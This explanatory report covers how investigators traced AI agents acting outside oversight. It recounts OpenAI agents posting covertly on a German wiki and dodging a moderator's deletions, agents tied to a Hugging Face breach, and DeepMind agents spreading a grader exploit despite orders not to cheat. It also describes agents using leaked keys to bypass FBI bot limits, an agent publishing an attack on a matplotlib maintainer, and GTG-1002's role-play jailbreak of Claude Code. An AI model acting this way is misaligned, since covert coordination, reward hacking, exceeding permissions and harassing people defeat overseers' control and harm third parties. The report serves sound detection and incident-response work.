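Stopping that run would probably not have prevented the breach by itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs launched in July, so OpenAI would also have needed to find out why the June agents were cooperating and keep later agents from doing the same. A pause would have helped mainly by giving someone time to read the messages.

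Resuming the hacking tests on 7 July is harder to defend than letting the June run continue. By then OpenAI knew that the server had been under unauthorized control, and it could search the storage for an explanation. Whatever Stuckey's team believed at the time, it could have kept the tests off until someone had established what the intruder wanted and whether it would try again.

Staff with time to read only a few transcripts might have shortened the search in a fairly simple way, by starting with agents that had been stuck for a long time on tasks no model had ever solved. OpenAI later found 198 such tasks among ExploitGym's 898, and they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one.

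OpenAI now relies more on automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, and it claims that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company tuned its methods after learning what to look for, and it has not published how often the monitors raise false alarms. The 27 June alert did reach a person, who let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which addresses that problem more directly.

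## Agent messages on a German wiki: tracing activity to a model and a company

OpenAI's agents were also leaving messages on public websites that spring. In late August 2026, four researchers without access to the company's records found thousands of posts by AI agents on DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers. They concluded from circumstantial evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI, and the company confirmed it after they published on 4 September. This was not an ownerless outbreak, because the agents were working on tasks that OpenAI had set and could stop. But the researchers could see only what the agents had left behind, and anyone tracing an outbreak from outside would face much the same problem.

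### Looking for places where an agent could write

After the Hugging Face breach, the researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen wanted to know whether other agents were active on the internet. They had no alert to follow up, so they asked where a restricted agent could leave a message. Developers sometimes let agents read web pages but not post, by allowing only the kind of request a browser sends to fetch a page. Some old websites also accept edits through that kind of request. The group asked Kimi K3, an open-weight model, to list software with this weakness, and its suggestions included UseModWiki, a wiki program. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, recounts the search from the group's report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

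In one week of June 2026, agents made about 13,000 edits to DseWiki, or more than one a minute. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.

The wiki's moderator noticed the posts long before the researchers did. Agents began filling pages with links on 24 May, and the moderator removed them as spam on 2 June. That was a sensible guess, since open wikis attract a lot of spam, much of it links.

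Later posts were much harder to explain as spam. By 19 June the agents had noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. One warned the others that a "deletion sweep appears active alphabetically" and pointed them to a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. A spam script might have kept posting, but it would not normally work out the order of the deletions. Anyone who read that page closely in June could have recognized AI agents. The backup pages preserved the agents' messages, not the agents themselves.

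### Reconciling the published figures

News reports gave different totals. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported more than 15,000 agent edits on DseWiki. ICTbusiness reported nearly 17,000 edits but also about 18,000 posts on the same wiki. The figures are easiest to reconcile using eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), which counts roughly 17,000 edits on DseWiki and about 18,000 posts across all the sites the researchers examined.

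The dates differ because writers chose different start and end points. The researchers' timeline begins on 11 May, when agents left test links on another wiki. Activity on DseWiki began on 24 May, surged on 16 June and fell to zero on 22 June, followed by a short burst on a different topic on 1 and 2 July. The period from 11 May to 22 June is exactly six weeks. Including the July burst makes it more than seven weeks, which *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message* (Nolan, 2026) rounds to two months.

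The discovery lag was therefore about 15 weeks, from 11 May to late August. By then the agents had been silent for almost two months, so the researchers could not question them or watch how they reacted.

### How well each clue identified OpenAI

The researchers had to consider at least three other explanations. A hoaxer could have written the posts, another AI company could have been testing its agents, or an OpenAI customer could have been running agents on OpenAI's models. The last explanation is the hardest to rule out, and it was mostly missing from coverage of the wiki.

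About half the agents chose names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". These names are weak evidence against a hoax, because a hoaxer can type any name. They are better evidence that the agents did not come from another company, whose agents would have little reason to use OpenAI's name, although a model may describe itself as OpenAI's if its training text included a lot of output from OpenAI's models. The names do not help distinguish OpenAI's own agents from a customer's, which would also run on OpenAI's models.

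The network addresses were more useful for showing that the posts had a common source. On DseWiki, 98.5% of the suspected edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 different names among the posts, which might suggest thousands of unconnected visitors, but such visitors would have used many different networks.

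Azure is much weaker evidence of which organisation that was. OpenAI uses it, but so do many other companies, and a hoaxer could rent a server there. If one in five of the other possible sources would also have used Azure, finding Azure addresses multiplies the odds that it was OpenAI rather than one of them by at most five. The one-in-five figure is invented, but the true multiplier can't be very large because Azure is so widely used.

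The tasks suggested that a developer was running the agents. The agents had limited time to find facts on the web, and they pooled their answers to finish sooner. Ars Technica thought the test was probably meant to measure hacking ability, but the other accounts describe web research, which better fits tasks about construction wages and cancer statistics. An ordinary customer who wants a wage figure needs it only once and has no reason to give thousands of agents the same timed question, though a customer who builds tests or trains agents might.

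Sharing answers doesn't distinguish OpenAI's agents from a competitor's. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents running on its Gemini model and told the agents not to cheat. After about an hour, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes the trick had spread, and the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. DeepMind had given the agents a message board, so the experiment is no evidence that they would have taken over somebody else's.

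The researchers also found visits from OpenAI in the wiki's public server logs. Some came from ChatGPT-User. According to the AI Agent Index, a public database of AI agents, OpenAI documents this service as fetching web pages when ChatGPT users ask for them. Any ChatGPT user could therefore have caused such a visit by asking about the wiki. Another visitor can also falsely claim to be ChatGPT-User, although a website can check the claim against the IP addresses OpenAI publishes.

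Visits from addresses associated with OpenAI itself are stronger evidence, because its staff had little reason to open a dormant German wiki. But a hoaxer could have drawn them there by sending the company a link, or they might have come to investigate a customer. So the visits are good evidence that someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki, but weaker evidence that the agents were OpenAI's own.

The researchers put particular weight on the timing. They write, in a passage Clark quotes, that OpenAI found out and "a day later, agent activity plummeted". The main activity on DseWiki lasted 29 days. If it was equally likely to stop on any of them, the chance of its stopping the day after one particular visit was 1 in 29, or about 3%. If the researchers had visits on five different days to choose from, the chance of its stopping the day after one of them would be about 17%.

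Accounts also conflict over when OpenAI learned of the wiki. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter in early September that OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks ago", which sounds more like August than June. If nobody at OpenAI knew in June, the company did not stop the agents because of the wiki, and the fall in activity is a much weaker clue. Both accounts could be true if the staff who stopped the agents in June didn't tell senior officials. News of the message board inside OpenAI's own network had apparently also failed to reach senior staff.

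Even if OpenAI did stop the agents, it could have done so by closing a customer's account, and the posts would have ended just as suddenly. The burst in July could have come from a new test at OpenAI or from a customer opening a new account.

A hoax was possible but very unlikely. The hoaxer would have had to rent Azure servers, invent thousands of names and a believable test, watch the public logs, and stop when OpenAI visited. All of that is feasible, but hoaxers usually want an audience, and this one would have told nobody for more than two months. The posts also predated the Hugging Face breach, so the hoaxer could not have been imitating it.

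Together, the clues made OpenAI the most likely source, but they were less independent than they looked, because one Azure customer testing agents on OpenAI's models could have accounted for the names, addresses, tasks, visits and sudden stop. Ars Technica reports that the researchers described the link to OpenAI as an educated guess.

### What OpenAI confirmed and what it disputed

Before publication, OpenAI told Reuters that it couldn't respond properly to a report it had not seen. Reuters and the researchers had both declined to share it. After publication, OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident", which confirmed that the agents were its own. Nolan notes that the company did not say in its statement when it had learned of the activity. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

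OpenAI's remaining disagreement was mostly about how serious the episode was. It classified the activity as misalignment, meaning that its models had not followed human intentions, rather than as a security incident like the Hugging Face breach. It gave this as its reason for not disclosing the activity sooner. Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed this and denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

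Twelve days after the researchers published, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced that the company would track and disclose such cases. It came with six reports on unexpected model behaviour. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, these included cases of models using software repositories or websites to communicate, and OpenAI said the six were not a complete account of the cases it knew about.

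OpenAI's confession is much better evidence than any of the clues in the wiki, because the company could check its own records and had no reason to claim an embarrassing episode that wasn't its own. There would be no such confession if the agents had no owner.

### The volunteers' search for more sites

The researchers published their data with their report, and others began using it within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, who later found signs of the earlier probing at Hugging Face, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. Axios reported that by 10 September a group of volunteers called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Most had only a handful of posts, and nobody had independently confirmed much of this activity.

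Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes several of the finds:

- On a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki, agents posted links to help one another with their tasks, making nearly 30 edits from May to July.
- On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages, including some about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.
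- At Vanderbilt University, a public page of web statistics recorded agents requesting one campus news address tens of thousands of times.

The Vanderbilt requests contained the agents' queries to an FBI database of public crime statistics, along with somebody's access key. Another researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that the agents had searched the web for exposed keys and used them to get data from the FBI's site. The researchers said the agents had got around restrictions on bots but had not broken into a private database.

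The cancer task is better evidence of a link between sites than a shared name would be, because two unrelated groups of agents might both call themselves researchers but would be much less likely to work on the same obscure question in the same weeks. If agents on a text-sharing site were exchanging answers to a task that also appeared on DseWiki, OpenAI's confirmation that its models were active on one site would be good evidence that they were active on the other.

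Most of the new sites had no such confirmation, and at that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Matching phrases also became weaker evidence once the data was published on 4 September, because anyone could then copy them. A post that a server recorded in June still counts as evidence, but one that appeared in mid-September could easily be a prank.

Searching for familiar phrases also biases the results towards agents like the ones already found. A competitor's agents, or an ownerless population with different habits, could be leaving messages on hundreds of sites without using any phrase on the volunteers' list. The original search had a similar limit, since it looked for agents that could write only through websites with one weakness. An agent with unrestricted internet access could rent a private server and wouldn't need an old wiki.

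### Identifying the model

None of the clues on DseWiki identified a particular model. Investigators can use model fingerprinting to find out which model produced some text or behaviour, either by asking the agent questions or by analysing what it has already written. If a company runs the model on its servers, it can also compare the activity with its logs.

LLMmap, which Pasquini and two colleagues published in 2024, identifies the model behind an application by sending it a few carefully chosen prompts and comparing the answers with those of known models. Models differ in how they describe themselves, refuse requests and respond to odd instructions. With eight prompts, LLMmap distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, even when the applications gave the models different background instructions. In those tests, the applications answered whatever the researchers asked.

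An agent busy with its own task may ignore a stranger's questions. Pasquini's 2026 decoys get around this by withholding passwords until the intruder writes something. On DseWiki, somebody could have posted a question in June on a page the agents were reading, and some might have answered, but by August the agents were gone.

Analysing existing text works even after the agents have gone. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart text from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new text from these five 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the difference between the models was in their choice of words, and the patterns survived when another model rewrote or translated the text.

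That accuracy would not carry over directly to a wiki. The agents' posts often consisted of links and figures, which leave little room for style. The classifier also chose among only five models, one of which had written each text. It would misidentify any post by a sixth model, such as one that its developer had not released. With 17,000 posts, random errors would matter less, since about 16,500 correct answers would easily outnumber 500 wrong ones. But if the true model was not among the five, every answer would be wrong, and the answers might well agree with one another.

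Investigators can also look for patterns in agents' behavior. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded agents for using it, so later agents already knew to go there. If he is right, going straight to that wiki would have been a habit of one model that another company's agents were unlikely to share. OpenAI has not confirmed his explanation.

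Log matching can be far more precise. A company that runs a model on its own servers may have records of the text and time of each request and response. OpenAI could have searched its records for the exact warning about alphabetical deletion. If a long, unusual sentence appears in the logs a second before it appears on the wiki, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even without the text, a series of matching times can be strong evidence, as it was when Alibaba's team traced cryptocurrency mining to its own agent.

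Log matching has no accuracy figure comparable to those for fingerprinting, because the method's success depends on which records exist. The company may have deleted them or promised a customer not to keep them. Outsiders also have to rely on the company to search properly and report what it finds. OpenAI had the records of its hacking tests in July and still took nine days to connect its agents with the breach.

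The methods become less reliable when somebody runs an open-weight model, trains it further (fine-tuning), or combines several models in one agent:

| | Open-weight model | Fine-tuned model | Several models in one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Can name the model, which anyone may be running | New training may change the answers | Different models may answer different questions |
| Analysing text and behaviour | Can name the model, which anyone may be running | New training may change the style or imitate another model's | The text may mix several styles |
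| Matching logs | The developer has no logs if the model runs elsewhere | Works only if a company hosts the new version and keeps logs | Each company sees only part of the activity |

Open-weight models weaken log matching the most, and an outbreak would probably run on one. Cloud companies might still have network connection records, but these would not normally include what the model wrote.

Brief fine-tuning on a narrow task may leave most of a model's habitual vocabulary intact, so investigators may still recognize its model family. But anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and release it under a new name, so a list of known models will always be out of date.

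### From a model to an operator

Even identifying the model with certainty would not have shown who was behind the DseWiki posts. It would have ruled out a competitor that used only its own models, but not OpenAI's customers, who also use OpenAI's models. An open-weight model could be run by anyone who has downloaded the files.

Finding the operator usually requires records that connect activity to an account. The researchers had a promising lead in the Azure addresses, because Microsoft could have compared the addresses and times with its customer records to find which account was using each server. Microsoft would have had good reason not to give that information to four volunteers, but it could have contacted the customer itself or answered a legal request from the police.

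An account may still lead to the wrong person, because a criminal can open one with a stolen identity or take over somebody else's. Even when the records are accurate, the person who opened the account and started the agents may have stopped paying attention to them months ago.

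## Agents that keep running without an active owner

Some people leave agents running and rarely check on them, and a few developers are trying to build agents that need no owner. Somebody can usually still switch these agents off, so they are not a rogue AI outbreak, but an outsider could easily mistake them for one.

Many of these agents hold cryptocurrency wallets, which need no bank. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against reading much into this. A wallet lets an agent pay for things, but whoever runs its model or server can still shut it down. The four cases below vary in how much the agents depended on people.

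| | Truth Terminal | Spore.fun | Automaton | Matplotlib agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Andy Ayrey, an artist | Phala Network's team, then parent agents | Anyone who runs Conway's code | An anonymous operator |
| Who pays | Unclear, though it received large gifts | The agents, from sales of their own coins | The agents, according to Conway | Presumably the operator |
| Who can stop it | Ayrey | The developers | Whoever runs its server | The operator |
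| Who benefits | Ayrey's project, holders of a related coin | Coin traders, Phala's network | Conway, if agents rent its servers | Nobody obvious |
| Does it copy itself? | No | Yes, under programmed rules | Conway claims so | No sign of it |
| Outside checks on its independence | Reporting that contradicts the strongest claims | An academic case study | Little beyond the makers' claims | Public activity records, but an unverified operator |

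### Truth Terminal and its guardian

Ayrey created the chatbot Truth Terminal in 2024 and let it post on X. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, the chatbot endorsed a new cryptocurrency called GOAT, and its holding was soon worth over $1 million. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes a bot that independently manages its X account and wallet.

Ayrey had much more control than that. Blockworks reports that the AI wrote the posts but Ayrey approved them. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports that he also managed the wallet and planned to move it to a trust or similar body. Accounts differ on who created GOAT. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) credits the bot, while Blockworks reports that somebody else launched the coin and the bot endorsed it.

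By October 2025 Ayrey was building a non-profit foundation around the bot, according to the BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025). He asked the bot what it wanted and tried to do what it said. An agent can hold the key to a wallet, but *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that it cannot own assets or make binding agreements, and needs a human sponsor to vouch for it. An investigator who found the wallet would therefore still have had a person to contact.

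### Spore.fun's sealed agents

Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out secure computing, tried to run agents without a guardian. In December 2024 they launched Spore.fun, whose agents ran in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The agents created their passwords and wallet keys there, so their makers never saw them. The processor could also prove which code was running, so outsiders could check that nobody had swapped it. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes another agent of this kind and notes that bots like Truth Terminal had no way to prove their autonomy.

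Each Spore.fun agent issued its own cryptocurrency and paid for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the software created a child agent with slightly altered settings. An agent whose coin failed to reach that value in time, for example within 14 days, shut itself down.

Hu and Rong followed the project for four months using blockchain records, 17,214 posts by the original agent, and interviews with two developers. They found that the agents funded themselves and reproduced. The original agent had 13 descendants, but by 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. This is the best-documented of the four cases, though Phala supplied some of the data.

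The agents still depended on their developers, because the sealed hardware kept people from reading an agent's keys but not from turning off the machine. Automated traders ruined the early launches by buying up new coins the moment they appeared, and the developers twice rewrote the launch procedure to protect later generations. The developers also had a kill switch. One of them told Hu and colleagues that the server stopped running any agent whose coin had lost value for two weeks, while Hu and Rong write that the developers could terminate any agent at will.

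Spore.fun's copying was also more limited than the self-replication in Palisade's tests. A child agent inherited a file of settings and ran on a server funded by its parent's coin, and every agent used the same language model. The server rent went to Phala's network, so an investigator who traced the payments would probably have reached the organisation that built the agents.

### Whether Automaton pays its way

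Conway Research describes its Automaton as a self-replicating agent that needs no human operator, and adds, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Its creator, Sigil Wen, gave an interview in February 2026. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), thousands of agents were already running and using up $1,000 in server credits within minutes as they competed to make money.

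Those figures are for spending, but an agent supports itself only if it earns at least as much as it spends. An agent that used $1,000 every ten minutes would need to earn $144,000 a day. Conway would have to show what its agents earned, who paid them, and who supplied the credits to back up the claim. Wen has also bought more servers for Conway's own cloud service, and any agent running there depends on a company that could switch it off. The code is open source, though, so people can run the agents elsewhere.

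Wen describes building such agents in the open as safer than building them in private. Open code lets defenders study an agent before they encounter one, but it also gives anyone a starting point for building an agent with fewer limits.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set a stricter standard: an agent must pay for and extend its own operation without human involvement. They consider such agents a near-term possibility. None of the four cases clearly meets this standard, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), another survey, places self-funding agents among the sparsest areas of the field. Many agents are called "autonomous", but few seem able to keep running once people stop maintaining them.

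### Why people build agents they cannot override

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying such agents and analyzed ten public talks. They found that the main motive for deploying them was distrust of the people who would otherwise be in charge. For example, the founder of a cryptocurrency can sell a large holding without warning and leave other investors with the losses. If only the agent has the key, the founder can't do this. One builder also liked that an agent could keep applying an organization's policy as people came and went, without anyone having to wake up at 3am to approve a payment. Since the payments appear on a public blockchain, members can check them against the policy.

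This argument is reasonable for a narrow job, such as paying out grants under fixed rules. It is weaker for an agent that runs on a language model, because strangers can persuade the agent to do things. Hostile users sent one Spore.fun agent so many messages about a token that it came to believe it owned that token. Sealed hardware would stop a founder from taking an agent's money, but it would not stop someone from persuading the agent to give the money away.

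The hardware also leaves whoever writes the code, and anyone with the right to update it, in a position of trust. A Spore.fun developer described several ways to control updates, including a single key, a group of keyholders and a vote. A responder trying to stop an agent would want to find whoever can update it.

Without a kill switch, builders may be unable to stop an agent that misbehaves, but whoever holds one has the power that the design was supposed to remove. One person interviewed by Hu and colleagues warned that it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good and will not start again elsewhere. Another thought most current agents would collapse if somebody cut off their data feeds or access to outside services. Hu and colleagues describe agents in sealed hardware as unstoppable by design, but their interviews suggest that few agents are unstoppable yet. The sample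 was small, and most interviewees build or fund this technology, so they had little reason to understate how independent it is.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it because the project requires human involvement in new code and had set that task aside for beginners. The agent then published an 1,100-word post attacking him by name. Willison noted at the time that the agent seemed to run on OpenClaw, a program that lets people set up their own agents.

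Nobody claimed the agent for six days. Shambaugh found from its public activity that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was acting, but didn't show whether anyone was supervising it. He also tried to work out the operator's time zone, but the agent was often replying to other people, so he thought the results mostly reflected when American users were awake. The agent's own statements were no more help, since it claimed in one comment both that it had an operator and that it had deployed itself.

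Shambaugh asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. To prove ownership, the owner had to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would have shown that the sender controlled the account, but the agent controlled it too and could in principle have passed the test.

Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* recounts that the agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" and switched it between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. They mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, and when it reported comments from other people, they usually told it to respond without asking first. They denied ordering the hit piece or reading it before publication. Afterwards they told the agent to act more professionally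 and left it running.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. Some of the evidence comes from the operator, who had reason to play down their role.

According to the operator, the agent always had an owner, and someone was receiving its messages while Shambaugh was publicly asking whose it was. People whose agents have caused trouble have good reason to keep quiet, so the fact that nobody claimed this one was weak evidence that nobody was in charge. When the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its account soon became inactive.

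### An owner who loses interest

If the operator had instead forgotten about the agent, an outsider would have had trouble telling the difference. Suppose a programmer sets up an agent in January to fix bugs for paying clients. She rents a GPU server in her own name and opens a payment account with valid identity documents. The agent runs on an open-weight model, earns $1,500 a month and spends $1,100 on the server. In March she takes a full-time job and stops giving it instructions, and in June she stops reading its reports. In September she loses the phone she needs to log in and doesn't restore her access, but the agent keeps working.

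An investigator could ask who pays for the agent, who controls it, and who benefits from it. Here the three questions have different answers. The agent pays with its own earnings, the programmer no longer controls it, and the remaining $400 a month builds up in an account that legally belongs to her.

The cloud provider would probably consider the account to be in good standing, because the name is real, the bills are paid and nobody has complained. If the provider emailed to ask whether the owner was still using the server, the agent could read the message and answer yes. The provider would need a check that only she could pass, such as an in-person appointment, but it would have little reason to arrange one for a customer who pays on time.

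The agent would look like a small business to the payment firm. Clients pay in, most of the money goes to a hosting company, and the rest stays in the account. On a closer look, the firm might ask why the owner never takes any money out, since most business owners eventually pay themselves, but some people save. Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal called Know Your Agent, which would register agents and score their behaviour over time. This agent would have an excellent score because it does honest work and pays its bills.

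The police would have no reason to investigate until somebody reported a crime. If the agent did something like hack a client, the account records would lead them to the programmer, and they would probably think she was its operator. It is less clear whether she would be legally responsible for what it did after she stopped watching. Hu and colleagues argue that existing law does not deal well with agents that act without direct human commands, though one developer they interviewed assumed that anyone who can keep an agent running or stop it is responsible for what it does.

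All three would have correctly identified the account holder, but the agent lost its owner in June. Until then the programmer was reading its reports and could have stepped in, so she was still loosely directing it. In September she also lost the ability to stop it quickly, although the cloud provider still could. A single agent that a provider can switch off is not an outbreak, even when it has no owner. If the police called her in October and she regained access, it would have an owner again.

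The payments and the server's activity would look the same in May and July, so neither the provider nor the payment firm could date the change. A record of the programmer's instructions would help a little. Li (2026) found that OpenClaw agents on the social network Moltbook tend to post at regular intervals when left alone, and that human prompting breaks the rhythm. Months of unbroken rhythm would suggest that nobody was instructing the agent, but the programmer also gave it no instructions between March and June, when she was still reading its reports.

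A provider could avoid guessing whether an agent still has an active owner by requiring a person to renew the agent's permission to run every three months, through a check the agent could not pass. Spore.fun and Automaton instead shut down agents that run out of money, so an agent that earns enough can keep running after its owner has left. A renewal rule would stop that agent, but it would also prevent agents from outlasting the people who set them up, which some builders want.

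### How forgotten agents would hide an outbreak

A defender who hadn't heard of Spore.fun and came across its agents in early 2025 would have seen agents that had no visible operator, paid for their own servers, and created more agents. Those are most of the signs of an ownerless outbreak, but it would have been a false alarm, because the developers knew about the agents and could stop them.

Self-funding agents would make financial evidence in particular less useful if they became common. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 AI-run clusters, 100 were ownerless, and finding that no money reached a person raised the probability that a cluster was ownerless from 1% to about 17%. Suppose those 100 belong to an outbreak, and 2,000 of the other clusters are harmless self-funding agents whose earnings also reach nobody. The same finding would now apply to the 100 outbreak clusters, the 2,000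 self-funding ones, and 1 in 20 of the remaining 7,900, or 395. That makes 2,495 clusters, so the probability that such a cluster belonged to the outbreak would be only about 4%.

Analysts would also get used to them. The matplotlib agent complained publicly after a rejection, and 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another that wrote several angry blog posts after Wikipedia's editors blocked it. An analyst who has traced ten strange agents to careless owners will reasonably expect an eleventh to have one too. That guess will usually be right, so it will be hard to give up when an outbreak begins.

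Copying would still be a useful warning sign, especially if the new copies appeared on hijacked machines. A neglected agent that fixes bugs doesn't need to break into other people's servers. But if projects like Automaton succeed, lawful agents will also copy themselves to servers they rent, and rogue agents could do the same.

If a cloud provider suspends an unclaimed agent and nobody complains, it should keep a copy of the server's disk and look for the agent's files, wallet addresses and login details elsewhere. A forgotten agent could have a second server on the same account, but its files on other customers' machines would be much harder to explain by neglect.

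## Reports that overstated AI autonomy, and their effect on later warnings

Several of the best-known reports of AI acting on its own were exaggerated, and responders who get used to exaggeration may dismiss a true report of an outbreak. The reports were wrong in different ways, and some of the corrections also went too far.

### PromptLock, a prototype mistaken for crime

On 26 August 2025 the security company ESET announced the first AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) describes how the program, which ESET named PromptLock, sent a fixed set of written instructions to an open-weight OpenAI model and ran the short scripts that the model wrote in reply. The scripts listed the computer's files, inspected them, copied some out and encrypted them.

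ESET had found the samples on VirusTotal, a file-checking service, not on a victim's computer. It wrote that it had seen no actual attacks and that PromptLock was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. In its press release, ESET (2025) made the stronger claim that PromptLock "autonomously determines" whether to steal or encrypt data. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* then implied that criminals were involved, with a subheading about hackers finding a practical use for local AI models.

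The makers were researchers at New York University. They had uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal while testing it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *First AI-Powered Ransomware*. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET discovered where the prototype came from two days after the announcement, while ESET's own correction is dated 3 September, eight days after the announcement.

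Some of the correction was also wrong. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* reported that ESET had claimed to find the program "in the wild" (in real attacks), although ESET had specifically said it had not. ESET still calls PromptLock the first known AI-powered ransomware. That is defensible because the code did what ESET described, though ESET could not tell from the code who had written it or why.

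### Where the 80% figure came from

The claim about ransomware in general had much less evidence behind it. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), an April 2025 working paper from a programme at the MIT Sloan School of Management, attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks to groups that used AI. Its subtitle made the stronger claim that "80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells AI-driven tools for assessing cyber risk.

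The paper's total included every attack by any gang classified as a user of AI, whether or not AI had played any part in that attack.

The paper's tables show a second problem with the 80% figure. The 2,272 "AI" attacks are the combined 2024 attacks of eight gangs, from LockBit's 815 down to Funksec's 74. The supposed total of 2,811 adds only two more gangs, Play with 340 attacks and Medusa with 199, and leaves out every other ransomware group. The 80% is therefore the eight gangs' share of the attacks by those ten. Another table in the paper lists Play and Medusa as AI-associated too, which would make the figure 100%.

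In *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, Gooding (2025) points out that Siegel and colleagues never defined "AI-enabled", and that the US government advisories they cited on the gangs do not mention AI. Siegel and colleagues also described the 2017 attacks WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, though WannaCry used no AI.

The figure circulated for about six months. In September, Sivesind wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) that AI had "powered" the 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". At the end of October, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". MIT Sloan then took the paper down and posted a note that it was "being updated", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in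 ransomware was increasing and that somebody should find a way to measure it.

Correcting the report on PromptLock took days and correcting the working paper took months, partly because PromptLock's makers could say it was theirs. Nobody could do that for the working paper's 2,811 attacks, so the correction had to wait until somebody read the sources.

### The people behind Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Within days it claimed about 1.5 million agents. People shared screenshots in which agents founded a religion, discussed their own consciousness and proposed talking where humans could not read their messages. Some observers thought the agents were forming a society on their own.

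Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that the site's database was exposed. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The site didn't check whether a poster was an AI, so anyone could write a post and submit it as an agent.

Li, whose study of posting rhythms was discussed earlier in relation to forgotten agents, traced six of the most widely spread episodes. Three began with accounts whose irregular timing suggested that a person was prompting them, one was mixed, and two had too few posts to judge. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. However, the method can only detect ongoing prompting, so an agent that posts at regular intervals may still be playing a character that its owner wrote during setup.

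Many of Moltbook's agents were real and posted without being asked each time, but it was a mistake to infer from what they wrote that nobody had told them to write it. An alarming message is weak evidence of autonomy because a person can easily write or request one. The messages on DseWiki were more convincing because the agents there changed their behavior when a moderator began deleting their pages.

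### GTG-1002, which is still in dispute

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) differs from the reports above in that nobody has shown it to be false. It describes a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which the company believes the Chinese state sponsored. In September 2025 the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless.

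Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen credentials, and what data to take. Anthropic's accompanying announcement estimated that people intervened at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

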